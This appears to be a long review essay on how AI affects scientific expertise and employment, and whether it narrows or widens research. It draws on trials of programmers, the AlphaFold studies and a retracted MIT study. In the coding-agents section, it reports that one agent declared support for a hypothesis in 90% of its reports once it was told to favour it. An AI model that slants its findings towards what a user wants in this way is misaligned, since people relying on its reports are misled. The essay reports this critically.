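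Evidence on a single question will rarely settle which view is right. If novices catch up with experts, for instance, AI may be making up for the novices' lack of skill, as the levelling view holds, or doing the work of both groups, as the replacement view holds. Employment would help distinguish these explanations, because a levelling tool gives more people a reason to do research, while a replacement gives institutions less reason to employ researchers. The views' supporters seldom spell out all these consequences, so some entries in the table are inferences from their premises.

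| If this view is right | Gap between experts and novices | Academic employment | Gap between institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Widens, at least in the number of sound results | Experts stay in demand; routine posts are less secure | Widens where experts cluster in rich institutions |
| Levelling | Narrows if AI makes up for missing skill; may not change if it only supplies missing help | Holds up, with more people able to do research | Narrows |
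| Replacement | Shrinks, because neither adds much to what AI does | Falls, for experts as well as juniors | Follows spending on compute |
| Concentration | Matters less than access: a well-equipped novice may outdo a poorly equipped expert | Leading posts move from universities to companies | Widens |

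## Do skilled researchers gain more than others?

For about six months, many people thought an economist had tested the amplification and levelling views on working scientists and found that experts gained most. His university has since disowned the study. The remaining studies are smaller or less direct, and several cover programmers instead of scientists. Some support amplification and others support levelling.

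### The study that seemed to settle it

Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported on 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large American company. By his account, the company randomized the rollout of an AI tool for discovering materials across its staff, and scientists who had it discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. He reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. His explanation was that AI had taken over 57% of the work of generating ideas, so scientists spent their time judging its suggestions, and the best knew which ones to test while the others wasted resources on false positives.

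On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in this study. The study had appeared to offer what the amplification view needed: a large sample, random assignment, real scientists and a reason for the gap. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, had raised concerns with the university. They asked people not to rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT has not published its review, citing student privacy law, so outsiders do not know exactly what it found.

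Readers should disregard this finding entirely, not just give it less weight. A study with a small sample or an imperfect control group still provides some information, but if nobody can vouch for where the data came from, the numbers are no more informative than made-up ones. The same applies to the study's explanation, because its evidence came from the same data. Experts may still be better at choosing which suggestions to test, and Schwartz's physics paper is a real example of an expert catching what a novice would miss. But the withdrawn study doesn't support that claim, and its withdrawal doesn't support the levelling view either.

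The figures spread widely before MIT acted. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists references to the paper by the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service, as well as coverage in *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Futurism also lists coverage in *Nature* and *The Atlantic*. Articles and reports written before May 2025 present the finding without a warning, and some may cite it without the author's name, as "a study of materials scientists". A claim that AI led scientists to discover 44% more materials, or nearly doubled the output of the best, probably comes from this paper.

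### Feedback for the authors of 31,020 preprints

The largest experiment on scientists that still stands seems to show that AI narrows the gaps between researchers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review) that first appeared on the repository arXiv between January and June 2024, and chose about half at random. An LLM wrote comments on each of those, and the team emailed the authors a private link to the comments. The other authors heard nothing. After excluding papers that already had a new version when the emails went out, the team had 15,542 papers with feedback and 15,478 without, across 150 fields.

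In the month after the emails, papers with feedback averaged 0.044 new versions each, compared with 0.039 for the others, a reported rise of 12.55%. Sending comments on 15,542 papers led to about 76 extra revisions. The effect on people who read the comments is probably larger, because the average includes authors who never opened the email.

The researchers then split the papers by who had written them. Revisions rose by:

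- 19.9% where none of the contacted authors worked in an English-speaking country;
- 26.4% for papers that cited relatively few earlier works;
- 20.2% for authors with a low h-index, a score based on how much a scientist has published and how often others cite it;
- 18.9% for authors early in their careers.

All four rises were statistically significant. None of the rises for the opposite groups was.

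This does not prove that AI feedback helps less established scientists more. The researchers tested whether each group's rise differed from zero, but the main text has no test of whether the two rises differed from each other, which is a separate question. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data, and a result is significant if that range excludes zero.

| | Estimated rise in revisions | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
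|---|---|---|---|
| Junior authors | 20% | 2% to 38% | Yes |
| Senior authors | 10% | −8% to 28% | No |
| Junior minus senior | 10 points | −15 to 35 points | No |

The gain is statistically significant for juniors but not for seniors, though the data are also consistent with both groups gaining equally or seniors gaining more.

In the real experiment, the language comparison comes closest to showing a difference, because the estimate for authors in English-speaking countries is almost exactly zero. Its P value is 0.98, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that far from zero 98% of the time. But the difference between the groups may not be significant. The paper gives the P value for the other authors only as below 0.05. If it is between 0.01 and 0.05, and the two estimates are equally precise, the P value for the difference would be about 0.07 to 0.17.

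All four comparisons lean the same way, which is some evidence. But they overlap, since authors early in their careers usually have a low h-index too.

A new version of a paper on arXiv is not necessarily better than the old one. Wang and colleagues compared old and new versions and found only a tendency for authors who received feedback to make more substantive changes, on points such as ethics and novelty. Nobody graded the papers before and after. A senior author may have left a paper unchanged because colleagues had already read it, or because the comments were wrong.

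Some authors may also have had a revision ready and posted it because an email reminded them of the paper. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because authors who got feedback also used LLMs more in later papers. Among authors who had barely used LLMs before, LLMs wrote an estimated 15.0% of the text in later abstracts by those who got feedback, compared with 14.2% for those who didn't. But an email showing what AI feedback looks like might increase LLM use even if the comments were poor.

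The design also removes the skill that matters most to the amplification view, knowing what to ask AI and when to press for a better answer, because every author received comments produced in the same way. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when scientists are given AI comments, but it doesn't test what happens when they direct AI themselves.

### Writing in a second language

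The levelling view looks strongest in writing in a foreign language.

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science*, studied 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 by authors in countries where English is not the main language. They treated articles as AI-assisted if their titles or abstracts contained words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared. They used a language model to score how closely each article resembled scientific writing from the United States.

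Relative to 2022 and to other articles, AI-assisted articles moved closer to the American style by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. These shifts are small, though the average score was already above 0.8 out of 1. The shift was largest for teams based in a single country whose language is far from English, and smaller for international teams with a co-author from an English-speaking country, as one would expect if AI does some of the work that an English-speaking colleague used to do.

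The method misses authors who edited out the telltale words. The study is also observational, so authors who used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. Filimonovic and colleagues also point out that writing more like an American doesn't make the science better.

Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, looked for signs that researchers outside English-speaking countries now need less help from other people. They counted words and authors in all 109,393 research articles that *PLOS ONE* published from 2019 to 2025. In 2019, papers with first authors in English-speaking countries were on average 728 words longer than papers with first authors elsewhere. By 2025 the gap had shrunk 39%, to 443 words. Over the same period, the average team on papers with first authors elsewhere shrank from 6.54 authors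 to 6.06, and the share of those papers with a co-author in an English-speaking country fell from 17.8% to 12.2%. Teams led from English-speaking countries stayed about the same size.

The timing fits the spread of AI, but the study did not measure who used it. Some of the change may come from a shift in who publishes in the journal. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers with first authors in Asia rose by about 52%, while the number from English-speaking countries fell by about 24%.

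The two studies suggest that AI is probably reducing the disadvantage some researchers have in writing English. They support the weaker version of the levelling view, in which AI gives capable researchers help they lacked. They do not show that AI makes up for a lack of scientific skill.

### What the trials of programmers found

Evidence on programmers is relevant here because much research now consists of writing code. Software companies also log their employees' output in detail, which makes large trials possible.

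The largest body of evidence comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which combined three trials covering 4,867 developers. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave randomly chosen developers earlier access than others to GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as a programmer typed. Developers who used it completed 26.08% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 6% and 46%.

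Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Output there rose by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, among developers who had joined recently, and by 8% to 13% among longer-serving ones. This time the researchers did test the difference, and it was not significant (P values from 0.21 to 0.28), though people often cite it as proof that AI helps novices most.

Time at Microsoft is also a poor measure of skill. Median tenure was between two and four years, so a programmer with 20 years' experience who had just changed jobs would count as short-tenure. Developers' output before the trial is a better measure of skill, and the gap between those groups was smaller. Completed tasks rose by 33% among the less productive half and by 24% among the more productive half (P = 0.65).

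Cui and colleagues did find significant gaps when they compared everyone who had been offered Copilot, including those who never used it. But recent hires were also more likely to take it up (82% had by the end, against 72% of others), so those gaps reflect both how many people used the tool and how much it helped them.

A smaller trial seemed to show that AI could slow experts down. In early 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. They already knew their code, so AI gave them little new information, and they had to check what it wrote.

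METR has since tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. From August 2025 it ran more than 800 tasks with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably drove away some participants too.

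The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of how AI affects experts. Neither trial included novices, so neither shows who gains most. Combining METR's first result with the Microsoft figures doesn't show that AI speeds up beginners and slows down experts, because those trials used different tools in different years, and one counted completed tasks while the other timed them.

A third body of evidence seems to show that experts gain more. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and ran it over millions of contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. Newcomers to the site used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced users for 28%. The researchers reasoned that, other things equal, this would narrow the gap in productivity. In a revised analysis, published in *Science* in 2026, Daniotti and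 colleagues estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6%. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of them work, senior developers gained, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit.

Beginners may use AI more and benefit less from it, so counting users is a poor way to measure gains. But a finding of "no significant benefit" for juniors does not prove that seniors benefited more, for the same reason that the arXiv results do not prove the opposite. The study also followed the same developers over time without assigning AI at random, and it measured how much code they contributed but not its quality.

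### Experts and novices on the same analysis

Two small studies come closer to research by watching people with different levels of expertise analyse data with the same AI.

Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 graduate students on a data-science course in spring 2025, some with computer science degrees and others from business. In a class exercise with about 15 minutes per task, the advantage of technical experience seemed to disappear. In homework, where students had ample time and could use AI freely, technical experience predicted who did well, but self-reported familiarity with AI and communication skills did not. Differences in how students used AI may explain this. Logs of their work showed that more experienced students wrote clearer requests and used AI to improve their plans, while novices mostly used it to fix problems such as error messages.

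In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using an AI agent. The task came from a real hiring test that gave applicants several days. The trap was that the dataset did not record who had left, a fact stated in the instructions.

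Without human guidance, the agent created a "likely to leave" label from some columns of the data and then predicted the label from the same columns. The model appeared to be more than 90% accurate because it was recovering the rule that defined the label, but it had learned nothing about who leaves.

The 12 novices handed in work that was about 15% more complete than the eight experts' work. The experts' analyses were somewhat more valid, averaging 59% against the novices' 50%, and the experts understood their own work much better, scoring 51% against 22%. Two experts, but no novices, noticed that their model was circular.

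But expertise did not guarantee success. Four of the six experts who built a model missed the flaw. Three of the eight scored zero on understanding because they left almost everything to the agent. One of them split the work among three sub-agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

This study can suggest explanations but can't confirm them, because it had 20 participants, all from one company, who rated their own expertise. Neither study shows whether AI widened the gap between experts and novices, because nobody did the 2026 study's main task or the 2025 study's longer homework without AI. In both studies, experts did better than novices when both had AI, but they would presumably have done better without it too.

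Other recent research also leaves this question open. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* reports that climate scientists who used an AI assistant to write an assessment all estimated that they worked at least twice as fast, and 31% put the gain at more than tenfold. These were guesses, and the study did not compare skill levels. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) found that AI raised novices' confidence in labelling posts more than experienced researchers', but greater confidence does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Alimena (2026), in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, describes an experiment with 69 students, researchers and professional developers. With AI, the median participant's work was more than twice as complete, but median correctness on questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%.

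### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement goes away once the studies are sorted by how easily a user can check the AI's output. Most people who read English well can see whether a paragraph in English is clear, so AI helps weak writers catch up. Copilot's early suggestions were short, and a programmer could often run the code to see whether it worked. The flaw in the employee model was harder to notice because the notebook ran without errors and showed an excellent score, and only someone who understood how the label was made could see the problem. Experts have an advantage on such tasks, though the 2026 study suggests it is smaller than the amplification view assumes.

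Time matters for a similar reason. Under a tight deadline nobody checks much, and a novice who accepts whatever the agent produces can look as good as an expert, or better. With more time, experts can use what they know. Short laboratory trials may therefore suggest that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts more than it does in research, where projects last for months.

People also gain less from help with things they already do well. METR's first volunteers were working on code they knew well. A professor whose colleagues read every draft gets less from AI comments than a student with nobody to ask. The volunteers and the professor already had skill or support in the task AI helped with, so these cases are weak evidence about how much skilled scientists gain from AI on tasks outside their specialty. A biologist with excellent judgement and poor programming might gain more than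 either a good programmer or a poor biologist.

The studies provide less evidence about skill in using AI. In the economic models of Agrawal and his co-authors, scientists who have mastered the tools gain the most, and the amateurs' victory in the 2005 chess tournament suggests that such mastery can outweigh expertise in the subject. In the 2025 classroom study, however, technical experience predicted success but familiarity with AI did not. This may be compatible with the earlier evidence, because students who say they use chatbots a lot have not necessarily learned to direct them well. The 2026 study suggests that subject expertise and skill in using AI also depend on each other. Experts who broke the task into steps and criticised the agent's work understood the result, while those who handed everything over did not.

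The evidence best supports the view that AI narrows the gap between experts and novices in writing, and perhaps in routine coding, but that experts keep a lead where errors are hard to see. There is currently no sound evidence that AI multiplies an expert's output by more than a novice's, which is the strongest form of the amplification view. There is better evidence that novices gain proportionally more, but it comes mostly from programmers using older tools, and the differences between groups are rarely significant.

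### A trial that could decide it

A decisive trial would compare specialists with equally able researchers from neighbouring fields, so that the groups differed more in subject knowledge than in general ability. Within each group, the trial would randomly assign access to AI and training in it. This would separate the effect of subject knowledge from the effect of skill with AI.

Everyone would do the same tasks over several weeks. Some tasks would have answers that are easy to check, and others would contain a hidden flaw like the missing label. Graders who didn't know who had used AI would count how many results each person produced and how many were correct. The outcomes below are invented to show which results would support each view.

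| Sound results per novice, without and with AI | Sound results per expert, without and with AI | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 and 18 | Strong amplification: AI multiplies experts' output by more |
| 2 and 6 | 6 and 18 | Weak amplification: the multiplier is the same, but the gap in results grows |
| 2 and 8 | 6 and 10 | Levelling: the gap shrinks but expertise still helps |
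| 2 and 20 | 6 and 20 | Levelling, or the start of replacement: expertise no longer affects output |

Such a trial would need many people. If experts and novices each make up half the sample, the margin of error on the difference between their gains is twice as wide as on the average gain. Detecting a difference as large as the average gain therefore takes four times as many participants as detecting the average gain, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many. At Microsoft, completed tasks rose by 39% for recent hires and by 13% for longer-serving developers. That 26-point gap is as large as the average effect across all three companies, but it was still not statistically significant.

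The harder problem may be finding people willing to work without AI. METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks so they cannot hold back the ones they want AI for. Another option is to give everyone AI but assign some people an older model and others the newest. This would show whether better AI widens or narrows the gap between experts and novices, though not what AI adds compared with no AI, and researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models.

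## Do gains for individual scientists add up to better science?

Even a trial that settled which scientists gain from AI would leave open whether science as a whole gains, because some of one researcher's gains may come from others' losses. Papers cite a limited number of earlier works, so when AI users attract more citations, other scientists probably get fewer. Extra results help a field only if they are sound and new, and if other scientists have time to read and test them. The growing backlogs of untested hypotheses suggest that this time is already short.

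*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes five ways of measuring research productivity and concludes that they do not rise and fall together. The measures that rise with AI use are the easiest for academic evaluation to count. Supporters of the amplification view usually rely on those measures.

### A study of 41 million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues compared AI's gains for individual scientists with its effects on whole fields in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

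The researchers trained a small language model on articles from AI journals and conferences, then used it to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. Twelve experts labelled a sample by hand, three to a paper, and almost always agreed. Measured against their labels, the model scored 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

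Compared with other scientists, those who used AI:

- published 3.02 times as many papers a year;
- received 4.84 times as many citations;
- became project leaders, which the researchers defined as being the last-named author of a paper, after 7.33 years instead of 8.70, or 1.37 years earlier.

Teams that used AI were also smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members, meaning people who had not yet led a project. They averaged 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The number of established scientists differed less, averaging 3.58 in AI teams and 4.01 in others.

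For science as a whole, the results looked worse. Hao and colleagues measured how much ground a set of papers covers, which they call "knowledge extent". They used software to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. In each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found the centre of the group and measured the distance to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 non-AI papers and repeated both steps 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and the gap appeared in all six disciplines.

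They also measured engagement, or how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. Suppose ten papers cite one earlier paper. They form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers following up AI research, which in this example would mean about seven pairs instead of nine.

The researchers conclude that AI draws scientists towards popular problems with plenty of data. Of the explanations they examined for where AI spread, data availability mattered most, while a topic's funding and earlier impact hardly mattered.

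### How much of this is AI's doing

Much of the individual gain may come from a selection effect. In these data, scientists count as AI users only if they have published an AI paper, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If AI helped nobody and 0.75% of papers, chosen at random, counted as AI papers, a scientist with five papers would have about a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 50 papers would have about a 31% chance. AI users would therefore look far more productive than everyone else.

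Hao and colleagues compared scientists in similar positions early in their careers to check for selection, and the AI users still did better. This rules out some differences, but two scientists with similar starts can diverge later for reasons unrelated to AI, and the one who publishes more is more likely to have at least one paper that uses AI. The researchers think AI contributes to the advantage but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause, so a scientist who takes up AI can't count on publishing three times as much.

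The 4.63% narrowing result is a gap between two groups of papers, so it does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it used to. Papers that share a method usually cover fewer topics than a mixed group. Papers that depend on electron microscopes would probably look narrow too, but few people would conclude that the microscope narrowed biology. The gap is more worrying if AI papers replace other work than if they add to it, and this comparison doesn't show which is happening.

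The lower engagement is also ambiguous, because some of it may come from AI methods being useful in many specialties. Papers that cite a given AI paper cover slightly more ground (3.46% more) than papers that cite a non-AI paper, and scientists in distant specialties have less reason to cite one another.

Finally, most of the AI in the study is old. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise images. The researchers had only about two years of data from after ChatGPT appeared. The pattern looked similar in those years, but they call that part of the analysis preliminary.

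Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) found a similar concentration in *When AI Meets Science*. They used a language model to read the abstracts of 227 million works and identify those that used AI to collect or analyse data. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of the AI works about 20 percentage points larger than their share of other works. The paper makes the same kind of comparison between groups as the earlier study and draws on the same database, so it adds less support than a fully independent study would.

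Castro-Torres and colleagues also looked at retractions, which are a rough sign of unsound work. In the social sciences and nearly all health fields, journals retracted AI-based works more often than other works. In dentistry, for example, they retracted 0.92 per 1,000 AI-based works and 0.44 per 1,000 others. In most of the physical sciences and engineering, where researchers often develop AI methods themselves, AI-based works did not have the highest rate. This may mean people who understand the tools misuse them less, which would support the amplification view. But journals also retract papers for fraud, and the study did not separate fraud from honest error.

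### More manuscripts, and less to learn from the prose

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences) between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI writing, they had an LLM rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choice with that of the originals. They counted authors as LLM adopters from the first month in which one of their abstracts looked AI-assisted. Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

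They then asked whether good writing still indicates good research. Among papers without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more elaborate prose were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

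Editors and reviewers have long treated careful prose as a rough sign of careful work because it took effort to write. With AI, it no longer does, and the number of manuscripts is growing. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would offset some of the help AI gives to researchers who write in a second language.

The rise in output is much less certain. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper can produce an apparent rise even if AI has no effect. An author who posts five papers in a month gives the detector five chances to flag one, so the first detection tends to fall in a busy month. Earlier months contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to have few papers. Later months are ordinary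 but look productive by comparison.

The size of this false rise depends on how often the detector flags papers. Suppose an author's output varies randomly around a steady average, and each paper has a probability p of being flagged. Average output in the month just before the first detection is 1 − p times the normal level. If p is 0.3, that month averages 70% of normal output, so the months after the detection look 43% more productive (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) because of the method alone.

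Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and got an average rise of about 43%. They then replaced the AI detector with rules that had nothing to do with AI:

| What counted as "adopting" an LLM | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| An abstract that the AI detector flagged | about 43% |
| An abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | about 45% |
| A paper chosen at random | about 35% |
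| An abstract that the detector flagged before ChatGPT existed | about 12% |

LLMs may still raise output, and Renault and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But the 36% to 60% figures are no longer good evidence that they do. The same problem affects the finding that authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, by as much as 89%. If the detector flagged their abstracts more often, the false rise would be larger for them. The result about prose still holds, because it comes from comparing papers with each other and does not depend on when anyone adopted AI.

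Kusumegi and colleagues also found evidence against the fear that LLMs narrow research by sending everyone to the same famous papers. After Microsoft added an LLM to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened slightly newer and less-cited papers. An LLM can find a useful passage inside a long book that a search by title would miss. But reading more widely doesn't guarantee more varied research.

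### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

AlphaFold is a better test of how AI affects a field, because its predictions arrived suddenly and added new information about only some proteins. Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. When Google DeepMind and its partners released the first large batch of predictions in July 2021, researchers had determined structures for only about 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a leading curated database.

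In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) used the difference between proteins with and without a known structure as a natural experiment. AlphaFold's predictions added little when the structure was already known, but otherwise they were often the first structural information anyone had. If AlphaFold changed what scientists study, research on proteins without a known structure should have grown faster after 2021.

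Before AlphaFold's release, research on proteins with and without known structures had been growing at similar rates. Afterwards, papers about previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and the gap had reached 35% to 40% by 2024. These papers were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a fairly similar one had a known structure, the increase shrank to between 7% and 17%.

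The shift is large in proportion but started from a low base. Solved proteins had nine to 18 times as many papers each before AlphaFold, so they still get more attention per protein. In early drug research, Hill and Stein looked at laboratory tests of whether candidate drugs act on particular proteins. They found no significant shift towards the newly predicted ones, though the estimate is imprecise. A chemist who knows a protein's shape still needs to know what it does and whether it matters in a disease. Finding that out takes years, and the new basic research may be doing some of that work.

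AlphaFold has so far complemented the scientists who determine protein structures by experiment, though many people expected it to replace them. These scientists have kept depositing new structures at about the same rate since 2021, and many use AlphaFold's predictions to do so. The most common technique for interpreting X-ray data needs a similar known structure as a starting point. For proteins with no known relatives, use of this technique rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half of cases. Hill and Stein point out that experimental work may have continued partly because tenured scientists prefer to keep doing the work they were trained for.

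Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change in what those experimenters study. The share of their projects on novel proteins, unlike any already solved, had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

The change was concentrated in proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted with high confidence, and in papers that cited AlphaFold. Laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic, which might have encouraged new projects, but the reopening would have affected other proteins and papers too.

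Sun and colleagues also show how a field-level gain can look like a loss. Structures from papers that cited AlphaFold fitted the experimental data less well than other structures did. This was because scientists were using AlphaFold on harder proteins, and the difference vanished when Sun and colleagues compared structures that started from equally sharp data. A count of papers or an average quality score would not have shown this.

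### Do coding agents all do the same analysis?

AI could also narrow the methods scientists use. If thousands of them rely on the same model, they may all make the same choices and the same mistakes. Combining their results would not remove those shared mistakes, just as averaging a thousand readings from a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still gives an answer two degrees too high.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) simulates this problem. As AI does a larger share of the research, the number of studies grows and random errors average out, but errors the studies share do not. In the simulation, a field's knowledge was highest at an intermediate level of AI use. On a scale where 1 means that the field's estimates are exactly right, knowledge was 0.76 under full automation, and it fell to 0.56 if studies that found no effect tended to go unreported.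 The result depends on the assumption that AI makes studies err in the same direction.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption. In an earlier project, 73 research teams had analysed the same survey data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and his colleagues gave the same task to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each.

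Claude Code fitted about 53 statistical models per attempt and Codex about 18, while a random sample of 20 human teams fitted about 16. All three groups mostly found no clear effect.

The researchers conclude that Codex matched the human teams in variety and that Claude Code exceeded them, but one of their own measures suggests that Codex's models varied less than the human teams' did. They recorded which of 174 possible choices each model made, such as which countries to include, and compared the models in pairs. Of the choices made by either model in a pair, the typical share made by both was about 45% for two human models and for two from Claude Code, but 70% for two from Codex. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of country samples than people did. Much of the disagreement among the human teams came from that choice, so a literature that relied on agents could look more settled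 than it should.

The agents differed more in how they drew conclusions. When the researchers told them to pick the results that best supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its reports that declared support rose from 10% to 90%. Many of these reports gave no rule for what would count as support. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%.

In a separate test, the researchers told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, and the agents' estimates did not change. This does not show that agents are less biased than people, because the human comparison rests on a disputed finding that researchers' political views shaped their estimates. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, trace that finding to a coding error that dropped 80 data points from four teams.

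The experiment covers one question, one dataset and two agents, so it cannot show what happens when a whole discipline uses such agents. But it suggests that shared tools don't necessarily produce identical analyses, and that a user who wants a particular answer may be a bigger danger than uniformity.

### When to expect narrowing

Sun and colleagues offer the most useful explanation of why AI might narrow one field and widen another. They consider a scientist who can take on only one project and weighs each option's chance of success against its value. An AI tool's effect on that choice can depend more on where the tool helps most than on its average accuracy.

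In the made-up example below, a discovery about an unfamiliar protein is worth three times as much as one about a familiar protein, and both projects cost the same. The expected payoff is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the discovery.

| | Familiar protein (worth 1) | Unfamiliar protein (worth 3) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% chance, payoff 0.60 | 10% chance, payoff 0.30 | Familiar |
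| Tool that helps most where data are plentiful | 90% chance, payoff 0.90 | 12% chance, payoff 0.36 | Familiar, by a wider margin |
| Tool that helps most where data are scarce | 66% chance, payoff 0.66 | 30% chance, payoff 0.90 | Unfamiliar |

Both tools help every scientist who uses them, because they raise the chance of success on every project. But the first pushes the field towards what it already knows, while the second pushes it towards areas it knows less about. AlphaFold seems to be the second kind, because it learned general regularities in how proteins fold and could apply them to proteins for which nobody had solved a similar structure. Many of the older methods in the *Nature* study are probably the first kind, because they find patterns in large existing datasets and are little help where no such datasets exist.

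Career incentives push scientists in the same direction as the first kind of tool. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, argues that universities and funders already reward safe projects that reliably yield papers, and that AI lets scientists produce more of them. But structural biologists also need papers and grants, and AlphaFold still led them towards neglected proteins. Incentives may determine how scientists use a tool that speeds up everything equally, such as a writing assistant, but a tool that makes risky projects much safer can change which projects the incentives favour.

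More capable AI may also have a different effect from weaker AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. Limited AI makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists do more of it, and only highly capable AI leads them to pursue novel research. If Gans is right, evidence from the machine learning of the 2000s and 2010s is a poor guide to the effects of current systems. So far this is theory, and AlphaFold is a single case.

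AI is therefore most likely to narrow a field where the tool needs large existing datasets, careers depend on the number of papers, and nobody checks for errors that arise because everyone uses the same model. It is more likely to widen a field if it makes reliable predictions about things nobody has measured and scientists have the laboratories to follow them up. The slow response of drug research to AlphaFold suggests that the laboratories are harder to secure than the predictions. Hao and colleagues similarly think AI should be designed to help scientists gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data.

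## Will experts still be needed as AI improves?

Structural biologists still had plenty to do after AlphaFold, because someone had to decide which of its predictions to follow up. Supporters of the amplification view expect human judgement to stay scarce in this way. The 2026 results are the hardest test of that premise so far. In some, people did little more than give the AI a problem, while in others specialists guided the work closely and corrected faults the AI had missed.

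### Mathematics with very little direction

In early 2026, AI-written proofs still needed experts to judge them. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge in which leading mathematicians set research-level problems from their own specialties. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it is hard to tell without expert review whether such proofs are correct.

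By August, OpenAI could supply a computer-checkable version along with a proof. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal model found the arguments and wrote each one out for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. People helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, but OpenAI declined to claim human authorship. It put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took that as the price per problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

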